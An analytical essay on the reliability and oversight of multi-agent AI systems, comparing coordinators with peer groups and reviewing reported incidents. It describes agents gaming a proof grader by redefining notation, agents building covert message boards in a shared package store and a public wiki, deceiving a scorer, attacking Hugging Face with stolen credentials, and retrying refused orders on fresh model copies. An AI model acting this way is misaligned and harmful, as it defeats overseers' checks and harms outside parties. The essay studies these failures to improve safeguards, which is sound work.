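Trace-level amplification did not help predict success either. Its regression coefficient was close to zero (p = 0.658). Only its interaction with the single agent's success rate was statistically significant, which suggests that amplification may do more harm on tasks that single agents handle well. Little more could be learned from the regression, because each arrangement has the same amplification value on all six benchmarks. With only five arrangements, it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of amplification from that of the other differences between them.

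Single agents lost track of facts they had already established in 16–25% of cases, compared with 24% for independent agents, 11% for decentralised agents and 8% for centralised teams. Centralised teams had the lowest rate because the orchestrator combined the agents' work. Coordination also caused errors, such as misread messages or two agents taking on the same job. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, whose members had to follow two sets of rules at once.

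### What a check is worth

Suppose a job has ten subtasks, a worker gets each one wrong 2% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the job fails with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%

A coordinator that catches and repairs three quarters of the mistakes lowers the error rate per subtask to 0.5%. The job then fails with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

These results assume that the workers' errors are independent of one another and that the coordinator's errors are independent of theirs. If one misunderstanding would spoil all ten subtasks together, the job fails only 2% of the time without a coordinator, so adding one can prevent far fewer failures. If the workers' errors are independent but the coordinator shares their blind spots, it might catch only a quarter of their mistakes. The job would then fail 14.0% of the time, not much better than with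 no check.

The calculation also leaves out the coordinator's own mistakes. If the coordinator divides the job wrongly with probability c, the job succeeds with probability (1 − c) × 0.951. This is better than having no coordinator only if c is below about 14%. Most coordinators should stay below that on a job that divides easily, but the PlanCraft teams show how a coordinator can do worse by dividing a job that was better left whole.

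The same arithmetic applies when peers do the checking. If two peers read each result and each independently catches half the mistakes, a quarter get past both, and the failure rate is again 4.9%. Centralised and decentralised teams may have had such similar success rates in Kim and colleagues' study because both include a check. The independent team, which has none, was the worst of the four on five of the six benchmarks.

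It may also explain why appointing a chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment, since a chief executive can assign work without testing the results.

### When one agent is faulty

Ordinary mistakes are spread across a team, but Huang and colleagues studied what happens when one member is wrong most of the time and the others don't know it. They tested six frameworks running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with tasks in programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts.

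They created the faulty agent in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's instructions so that the agent would do its usual job but introduce errors that were hard to notice. In the second, software intercepted the agent's messages and corrupted about a fifth of the lines or sentences.

| Structure | Frameworks | Loss with one faulty agent (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 |
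| Peers | Camel, SPP | 10.5 |
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies on this basis. Their explanation is that an agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer and can reject a bad one. In MAD, for example, the judge hears two debaters on the same question, so one debater can be wrong without deciding the outcome.

That design differs from the orchestrator with three workers in the merger example. Each of those workers has its own part, so the orchestrator has no second version of the filings to compare with the first. MAD was protected because two agents did the same work. A chain such as MetaGPT has a single engineer, and if that engineer is faulty, no other agent has written the program.

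With only two frameworks for each structure, it is also hard to separate the effect of structure from the effects of other differences. For example, the frameworks had between two and five agents, and one of the chains could run its code to see whether it worked.

Faulty agents did more damage when they were higher in the hierarchy. In MetaGPT, programming scores fell to 22.0 with a faulty product manager and to 26.8 with a faulty engineer. In Camel, they fell to 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and to 29.3 when its assistant was. The assistant's role was to follow instructions, so it rarely questioned bad ones.

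Adding a check worked better than choosing the right structure. Huang and colleagues told each agent that it could challenge the others' work, and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. The Self-collaboration chain, the most fragile of the three structures, scored 43.3 with a faulty programmer and 75.0 once both measures were added. It had scored 76.2 without any fault, so the measures recovered 96.4% of the loss.

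However, some agents were easy to fool. All six frameworks could accept faulty code when a comment in it said the bug was already fixed. Newer models are probably harder to fool this way, so the study's figures may not apply to them.

*ResMAS* (2026) supports the idea that spare capacity matters, reporting that resilience generally increases with the number of agents and links. In one comparison with both held fixed, a hierarchy withstood errors better than a star with one agent at the centre. Rewriting the agents' instructions also improved resilience.

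### When a message goes missing

A team can also fail when every agent works properly but a message gets lost or arrives incomplete. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested this on 100 tasks, using newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. They built three teams with AutoGen, a general framework for exchanging messages between agents:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed it to an agent that made the decision.
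- The flat team was the same, with one extra link that took the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructed the worker, received its evidence and made the decision.

When their messages contained faults, the flat team completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%. The hierarchy offered no protection in this study because the supervisor had only one worker and one copy of the evidence, while the flat team's extra link carried a second copy. This explains the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchies did best.

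The size of the gap also depends heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test affected the worker's final report, which the extra link duplicated. When a message disappeared earlier, before the evidence existed, the three teams' results differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The test is good evidence for sending important findings by two routes, but not for flat teams in general.

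The worker could recover some losses without a second route. In website administration tasks, it called its tools repeatedly, so it could look up a lost table again. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 such losses in the sequential and hierarchical teams. In 82 cases the worker later received another table, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. A missing report usually stops the work, and somebody notices. When part of a report was missing but the rest looked normal, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. In one run, the verifier accepted a report that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The final answer happened to be right, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence no longer supported it.

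Switching to the flat arrangement fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a better model fixed only between 0.2% and 4.5%. A better model still cannot reason from a fact it never received. A simple program can at least check that a message contains every required field before the next agent reads it.

### How many agents it takes to outvote a liar

The worst case is an agent that tells different things to different colleagues. Computer scientists call such an agent Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. They proved that a group of peers can be sure of reaching agreement despite f agents of this kind only if it has at least

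n = 3f + 1

members. One liar requires four agents, two require seven and ten require 31.

Three agents cannot guarantee correct coordination if one of them may lie. Suppose A has to tell B and C whether to publish a report. A tells B to publish, but C says A told it to wait. Either A sent two different orders or C is lying, and B sees the same messages in both cases. If A is honest, B should publish. If A is the liar, B and C should make the same choice, whichever it is. Because B cannot tell these cases apart, it has no rule that is right in both.

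With a fourth agent, D, the honest agents can compare three reports of A's order and follow the majority. If A is honest, at most one of the three reports is false. If A is the liar, B, C and D are all honest, so they pass on exactly what they heard, compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

The proof assumes that every agent can reach every other, that messages arrive on time, and that recipients know who sent them. It also assumes that agents can lie about what others told them. Digital signatures prevent this, because C could not forge a signed order from A to wait, so smaller groups are enough.

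A trustworthy coordinator also reduces the number of agents needed to tolerate f liars. If every agent reports to it and all the honest ones give the same answer, it can take the majority answer, which requires 2f + 1 agents, or three for one liar and 21 for ten. Peers need f more agents because none of them can assume that the others have heard the same thing. The coordinator loses this advantage if it is a liar.

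The bound counts faulty agents whatever the cause of their faults, so it fits language models badly. A group of seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones, but if all seven are copies of one model and misread the same instruction, all seven are faulty and no protocol can help. The theorem also guarantees only that the non-faulty agents will agree, not that they will agree on the truth.

Agents that can judge an answer for themselves have an advantage over the generals in the Byzantine generals problem, who could rely only on one another's messages. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for peers that uses this advantage. Each agent answers a question, reads its neighbours' answers and scores them with its own model. It then discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a set number F and only if they score below its own, and revises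 its answer using the rest.

For this to work, the network needs enough links that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Otherwise, discarding F messages could split the network into parts that receive no information from each other. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for F = 3.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 100 mathematics problems with four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one attacker that always claimed to be certain. Under an earlier method, which relied on each agent's stated confidence, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%. With the new method, their accuracy ended between 77% and 80%, roughly where it had started. The new method therefore protected the stronger agents from the attacker, but they gained little from the discussion. Three rounds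 of discussion among seven agents also require 49 model calls, compared with seven for a simple vote. The protection depends on each agent's ability to recognise a bad answer, so it is weaker against mistakes that the agents share.

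## Central coordinator or peers: who can see, stop and answer for the system

Teams with a coordinator and teams of peers had similar success rates in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The choice between them matters more for oversight, because it determines how many places people must watch and how many parts of the system they must switch off once an agent does harm.

### One leaked customer list

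Suppose eight agents are converting a company's old customer files into a new format. One agent can't open its file, so it uploads the file, which contains the names and addresses of 5,000 customers, to a free conversion website. The conversion works, and the agent recommends the website to the others.

Before the upload, the coordinator's log shows which agent has which file. If peers divide the files among themselves, that information may be spread across eight logs. Nobody has a reason to check the logs yet, and a person could still pause the job without harm.

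The upload leaves the same traces in both systems. The data goes straight from the agent to the website, so only the agent's own log and the company's network equipment record it. A coordinator that receives the message "file 6 converted" has no sign of trouble. To observe actions as well as messages in one place, the company must send every agent's tool calls through a gateway, a program that records each call and can refuse it. A gateway works equally well for peers and for workers under a coordinator.

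In the system with a coordinator, the recommendation passes through one component, which can hold it back, and a person who reads that component's log can also catch it. In the peer system, the recommendation goes directly to seven agents. Any of them might object, but by then it is already in all seven agents' histories.

Suppose a person notices the problem after three files have gone out. Pausing the coordinator prevents new assignments, but each worker runs its own loop and can finish an upload it has started. The company also needs software that can end those loops, and the coordinator's list shows which ones to end. With peers, the person has to find all eight agents. If one keeps running, it may go on using the website and recommend it again to agents that restart. In both systems, the three files remain on a stranger's server, which the company cannot shut down.

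### When the coordinator is at fault

A coordinator can spread its mistakes to every worker, just as it can its corrections. Suppose the company asks it to remove customers who have bought nothing for five years from the mailing list, and it misreads this as an order to delete their accounts. It writes clear instructions for eight workers, who follow them correctly. They can't notice the misunderstanding because they haven't seen the original request. If eight peers had all read the request, one might have questioned the deletions, though copies of one model could easily misread the request in the same way.

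An attacker who takes over one worker gains that worker's permissions, while an attacker who takes over the coordinator can use the permissions of all eight workers. The workers also have no basis for flagging the coordinator's orders as suspicious. The attacker may not need to break into a machine, because an instruction hidden in a customer file could reach the coordinator through a worker's report. Limits built into the tools reduce the damage. For example, the database could block the deletion of more than 100 accounts a day without a person's approval, whatever the coordinator orders.

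An AI coordinator might also hide its workers' failures, as models did in the peer-preservation experiments. People therefore need direct access to the workers' logs, so that they don't have to rely on the coordinator's account alone.

When a coordinator crashes, its workers can finish their current tasks but then sit idle until it recovers. If it is unavailable 1% of the time, the whole team loses up to 1% of its working hours. Eight peers that are each unavailable 1% of the time also lose 1% of their working hours on average, but the others can take over a missing member's files. If their crashes are independent, the chance that all eight are down at once is 0.01⁸, which is practically zero.

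### Stopping peers and tracing what they did

The software that lets peers recover from a crash also lets them recover from a deliberate shutdown. Suppose a stop order reaches each of 100 peers with a probability of 99%. If the chances are independent, it reaches all of them with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A single surviving agent that can start new copies may rebuild the group. Cleaning up the machines is not enough either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI staff repaired a system after some agents escaped from it, but that the agents broke out again two days later, unnoticed.

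A more reliable method is to give every agent permissions that expire. Each agent might lose its tools after ten minutes unless a separate program renews its access. To stop the group, a person turns off the renewals, and within ten minutes every agent loses its access, including any that nobody had listed. However, the renewal program becomes a single point of failure, and it has no effect on an agent that has found another way to reach its tools.

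A company that owns all the agents can prepare such a stop in advance, but the host of a public forum can't. Moltbook, the social network for agents, soon had more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to Krebs on Security (2026). If its owner closed the site, the agents would lose a meeting place but keep running on their own users' machines. This independence can also be useful. Krebs on Security describes a report that one agent found a bug in Moltbook's code and others wrote and applied a fix.

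A harmful action is also harder to trace among peers because several of them may have contributed to it. One agent mentions the conversion website, another tries it with a harmless file, a third adds it to the shared notes, and a fourth uploads the customer list. The fourth agent's log shows who uploaded the list, but an investigator needs all four logs, with matching times, to explain the upload. This may not be possible in large groups. METR (2026) investigated the attack on Hugging Face using over a thousand very long transcripts, which were missing a small part of the relevant activity. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

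Investigators can know which agent acted without knowing who is responsible for it. Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, quotes a software maintainer who had rejected an agent's code. The agent then published an article attacking him, and he did not know who owned the agent. One reader replied that without the agent's prompt, nobody could tell whether it had acted on its own or on someone's orders. A coordinator with a known operator would at least give investigators a person to ask.

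### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a group of peers in which some agents cheated and others tried to stop them. The researchers asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to open problems. They wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and did not set out to test their honesty.

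Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, message one another directly and read a shared library, where every accepted proof was published automatically. They were instructed to produce genuine proofs and told that cheating would earn zero credit, but only an automatic grader enforced these rules.

The agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the group had legitimately solved 37 problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the grader then cut off part of an answer that contained nested brackets, so an agent named prover-theta defined the answer elsewhere in its file and submitted only a label for it. This worked, and prover-theta then found a much bigger gap. The grader searched for only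 four forbidden commands, which did not include the command for local notation, which changes what a symbol means within a file. For example, if a file redefines the equals sign so that "a = b" is true for any a and b, a conjecture about an equation keeps its wording but becomes trivial to prove.

The library published the fake proofs alongside the real ones. Other agents studied them, worked out the trick and saved it in their own reference files. Some later passed it on by direct message. The agents got through the remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes, or one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds while they were still working honestly.

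| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs until none were left |

The often quoted figures of 14% cheating and about a quarter resisting are therefore right, and Clark, The Next Web and Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, all report them. But the 14% figure makes the group look more honest than it was, because most of the agents never knew about the trick. Of the 38 that did know, 14 (37%) used it.

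The contest's rules rewarded cheating. The first accepted proof locked a problem for good, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof only for a fake to be accepted first. The agents that had switched to cheating also saw that nobody had punished the cheats. One concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

One whistleblower, prover-beta, looked through the library after losing a difficult problem and found the altered notation. It warned three other agents privately, filed formal reports that demanded disqualifications, and stopped work until somebody restored the integrity of the contest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, posted a public warning, reported the method and left. A third, prover-phi, asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents also proposed a better grader, including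 two of the cheats.

None of this stopped the cheating. Kumari points out that the agents could not remove a fake proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They could complain to the organisers through a feedback channel, but nobody read it during the run.

This case study covers one model, one kind of task and one flaw in a grader. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but other models or tasks could produce very different shares. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems as a test, and agents that suspect a test may behave better than usual. A researcher quoted in Cadena 3's Spanish-language news report *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* said that only five or six agents in the Hugging Face attack considered reporting the others, and that none did.

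### Open channels or isolation

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that developers should give agents open, monitored channels. In passages that The Indian Express quotes, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will build hidden ones. They also want agents to help make the group's rules, with penalties that start small and grow.

These ideas come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed a shared fishery, forest or irrigation system without a central authority. The communities that lasted had clear rules, a way for members to change them, people who watched for violations, and mild penalties for a first offence.

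The opposite approach is to keep agents apart and require central permission for anything that passes between them. This is appealing here because, without the library and the messages, each agent would have had to find the flaw itself. Some might have, since they all ran on the same model, but they could not have copied it from prover-theta.

The Next Web objects that cutting communication would have removed only the audit and left the cheating in place. This is partly right, because Prover-theta found the flaw alone. But the trick then spread through the library and messages, and the audit didn't save any of the problems. Isolation would also have ended the collaboration that the researchers wanted to study.

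It is also hard to maintain. Clark describes OpenAI agents that could read the web but were not supposed to write on it. They found a way to leave text on an obscure German wiki through their read requests, and researchers later counted 18,000 posts there. This supports the warning about hidden channels, but it does not show that agents with a good public board would avoid hidden ones, and the DeepMind study did not compare groups with and without a board. Activity on the wiki collapsed a day after OpenAI found out, so a central owner could still end it quickly.

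The case is also mixed evidence for open channels. Prover-beta could find the fraud only because the library was open to it, but 62 agents with the same access noticed nothing, and the 24 that objected had no authority. Kumari rightly cautions that the study doesn't show agents can govern themselves reliably. Ostrom's communities had years to develop their customs, whereas this contest lasted 84 minutes, so designers of such a group would have to supply the rules and penalties before it starts.

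A narrower form of central permission might have worked better than either extreme. If the library had held each accepted proof for an hour before publishing it, prover-theta could still have cheated, but it would have had to claim the other problems alone or tell others about the trick directly. A better grader would have helped even more. Paglieri and colleagues reject patches as the main answer because cheats are faster and more persistent than the people who repair the grader. Their argument is convincing against lists of forbidden commands, which will always miss something, but less convincing against the agents' own proposal to check in an isolated environment that the final theorem still meant what the original conjecture meant. That check would catch a redefined symbol whichever command had produced it.

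### Shared logs, separate brakes and graduated penalties

Peers can make their own decisions while a central log, which they cannot edit, receives a copy of every message and tool call. DeepMind's experiment came close to this, because the board, the messages and the library were all part of the organisers' system, but it had no alarm. The solution rate suddenly doubled, which was a reason to investigate because problems normally take longer as the easy ones run out. According to Cadena 3, the fake results included a proof of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A person who saw that announcement would probably have checked the proof.

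An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. The authority to stop a system should not depend on the coordinator, since the coordinator may be the faulty part. It should also be limited to stopping, so that whoever holds it can't use it to direct the agents. The holder should be able to stop part of the system and leave the rest running. In the DeepMind case, freezing the library would have slowed the spread without interrupting the agents that were still proving theorems.

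Giving agents the power to punish is riskier, because dishonest agents can use it too. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing businesses that share a lake. Half of the agents in each group were "bad". In the main version, the researchers had trained these on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the simulations. All agents knew the rules and could report violations, and under the simplest system any report removed the agent it named.

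The bad agents broke the rules more often and learned to report innocent competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared almost as quickly as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, including other bad agents.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. The scores below measure how well each system removes rule-breakers and spares the others, relative to random removal, which scores 1.

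| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same, but a rejected report removes its author | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the author's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

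Removing the author of a rejected report did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents sometimes make honest mistakes. The system in the last row reduces an author's influence instead. It gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed, f the number it rejected, and k the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. Take k = 3 and an agent with four confirmed reports and two rejected ones. Its reputation is 6/16, or about 0.38, so it now needs support from another agent. If every report counted equally, it would still have 6/9, the same as a newcomer, and could keep mixing true reports with false ones. A third false report lowers its reputation to 6/25, or 0.24.

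This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, though no system was best in all 12. It is a compromise between the two architectures, since peers supply the evidence and a central checker decides what to do with it. One weakness is that a clever agent might learn to fool the checker. Another is that the system simply divides agents into good and bad, while the DeepMind converts show that an agent can switch sides within minutes.

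Penalties for the accused can grow in the same way. In DeepMind's contest, complaints from three different agents could have frozen a disputed proof until a stronger checker had examined it. An agent would lose its credit only if the proof was confirmed as fake, and would be suspended only for a repeat offence. A false complaint would then do little damage. A simulation by Emergence, a start-up that helps small businesses build AI applications, illustrates the danger of skipping these steps. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents there believed false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The company ran and described the test itself, so it is more an illustration than firm evidence.

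Agents can now also report suspected misbehaviour by other agents to people outside the system, through two new hotlines described in Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, designed one for agents that can only fetch web pages. According to Cadena 3, such an agent writes its report into the address of the page it requests. The other hotline also accepts reports from people. Both could fill the gap left by DeepMind's unread feedback channel, but whoever reads the reports still needs a way to verify them and to reach someone who can stop the agents.

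### Who controls the coordinator

Whoever runs a coordinator can read all the agents' messages, decide which agent gets which job and change the rules for everyone at once. Misuse of this power can be hard to detect from outside. Suppose a shared coordinator distributes 1,000 jobs among the agents of 20 equally good delivery firms, so that each firm should receive about 50. If the operator secretly gives a favoured firm 80, the other 19 still get about 48 each. Chance alone would typically move a firm's total by about seven jobs, so no losing firm could detect the fraud from its own records. An auditor with the complete log would immediately see the favoured firm's 80 jobs.

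A coordinator also makes it easier to get round a refusal. A manager who wants something illegal done has to find employees who will do it, and those who refuse may remember the order and talk about it. Agents can refuse too, as DeepMind's whistleblowers did. But if a model refuses a particular order 90% of the time, a coordinator that can start a fresh copy after every refusal will need only ten attempts on average. It could also split the order into parts that look harmless, as the hackers in the GTG-1002 case did. If every attempt goes into a log that the operator can't alter, the refusals become evidence against the person who gave the order.

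Clark discusses an extreme version of central control, proposed by the research organisation Forethought, in which a superintelligent "nightwatchman" travels with every space probe to enforce a few basic rules in each new colony. Clark objects that rules nobody can challenge may be impossible to correct later, and that identical enforcers may all fail in the same way. These objections also apply to more ordinary coordinators.

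The usual protection against such power is to divide it. One party can run the coordinator, another can keep the log, and a third can have the authority to stop the system. Changing the coordinator's rules could require approval from two of them. This slows ordinary decisions, and in an emergency the parties might disagree while the agents keep running. It is therefore safer to let any one party stop the system alone and to require agreement before anyone restarts it.

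## The Hugging Face incident: isolated agents that became a coordinated group

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for cybersecurity tests and intended each one to work alone, without a coordinator or peers. Within a week, without any person telling them to, about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

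Two reports published on 26 August describe how this happened. OpenAI's report gives a technical account of the intrusion and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents reasoned and worked together.

### From separate runs to a message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret piece of text called the flag. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, Artifactory, which did not isolate its users from one another.

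Agents had already used this store to communicate during training. On 12 May one left a note asking for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and added their own. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found agents in an ExploitGym test using the store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy traffic from agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages were.

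The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were in contact again. The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. The agent that started it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed other agents using the store, so it asked them for help by writing the request as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Many agents on the board were trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the correct flags without solving the tasks. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

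On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then took some private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked this to its own agents on 20 July. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how they had obtained the flag.

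### The architecture that emerged

| | Design | Effective architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Strong models, each with only its own work to build on | The same models, with one another's tools and discoveries |
| Coupling | None | Strong, through messages, files and shared credentials |
| Number | Tens of thousands of separate agents | One group of about 1,200, plus the agents that never found it |
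| Diversity | Similar models with different tasks and budgets | About 95% one model, with specialised roles |
| Centralisation | No director and no messages | One main board and several informal coordinators |

The first coordinator owed its position to a large computing budget. About ten hours after the board began, a copy arrived with the same task as the founder and far more budget left. The founder passed on its notes, and this successor sent out hundreds of assignments. Some recipients then gave parts of the work to others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

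Communication in this group was highly centralised, but decisions were not. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. But the successor sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators took over.

Agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. They could ask others to hold off, claim ownership of a file or veto a plan. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 did this, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

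### What each dimension contributed

The agents were skilled enough to find flaws that neither company knew about, but their persistence also mattered. The internal research model that drove the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but OpenAI had trained it to keep working on difficult tasks. Agents were more likely to join the board when they had larger reasoning budgets and harder tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

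With so many agents, even rare behaviour was likely to appear somewhere. If one run in 10,000 would start a message board, a trial of 100 runs would have a 99% chance of missing this, but 20,000 runs would have an 86% chance of producing at least one board. Also, only a small minority of the agents had to find the board. The 1,200 participants were at most 6% of the agents, since "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

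The group could also learn things that no single agent could, however long it worked. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer at work. Some agents left behind small programs that would message the board when the scorer ran, and one of these programs revealed the beginning of the scorer's command. In principle two agents could have done this, but a large group made it easier to find volunteers whose budgets were nearly gone.

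The agents' similarity probably made cooperation easier. They often understood messages that seem too short to make sense to an outsider, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Copies also had the same ideas independently. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent wrote to it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and this time it spread. The agents' similarity may also explain their mistaken belief about the scorer, although having read the same paper could explain it too.

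The evidence for the shared channel's effect is more direct. On the morning of 11 July, one agent posted a working method for extracting data from Hugging Face. Within hours, the share of active board members taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The transcripts show agents reading about the attack and then changing their plans. But the channel did not create the willingness to break rules. On 13 May, when the first notes were only just turning into a board, an agent in training had already used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Without a channel, agents would probably have made many separate attempts to cheat, with far less chance of a large intrusion.

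Nobody can tell from this one episode how much each of the four factors contributed, because all four were present. To separate their effects, researchers would have to repeat the tests with only one change at a time, either closing the channel, using fewer agents or using a mixture of models.

### Training for teamwork

OpenAI believes that training models to work together also taught them to look for partners when their official messaging tool was switched off. When it later reviewed the internal model's training, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but that more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI also says the training rewarded some of this behaviour.

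Training for teamwork may also explain why agents accepted orders from strangers. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more ready to defer to others. This is plausible, but it is an inference that Wijk and colleagues did not investigate. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model without the teamwork tasks and checking whether it still followed assignments from the board. The cause matters because a side effect of one kind of training should be easier to remove than a general strategy that models learn because cooperation is rewarded. Anderson considers the general strategy the more worrying possibility.

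### Safeguards and refusals

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in OpenAI's products, without the usual product instructions, and without a second model to review risky actions. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the filters, but think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

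The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary users' agents would behave this way, but much better evidence about internal testing, where developers have good reason to remove safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident and improving its detection of this behaviour, so the claim does not show how well the monitoring would catch something new.

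A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another found a key that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it for that, although it kept using other stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the one that had found and posted the Hugging Face credentials.

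Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and confirmed that very few agents considered alerting a person and none did. In DeepMind's mathematics contest, by contrast, most agents that knew about the cheating objected. Selection is one likely reason for the difference. Anderson points out that an agent would rarely have found OpenAI's message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack are therefore not representative of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started.

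### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, and the larger set led them to revise their report considerably. They estimate that the final data cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

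METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from a few marked places, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they warn that its analysis may have made the agents seem more honest or better coordinated than they were. The message counts and the dates of the main events are more reliable than the explanations of why agents joined, most of which the investigators could not check by hand.

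### Two similar cases

During a web-retrieval task, other OpenAI agents similarly turned a German wiki into a message board, where they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Clark dates this incident to mid-June, about three weeks before the main Hugging Face board. Because the wiki was a public website, closing OpenAI's internal store would not have affected it.

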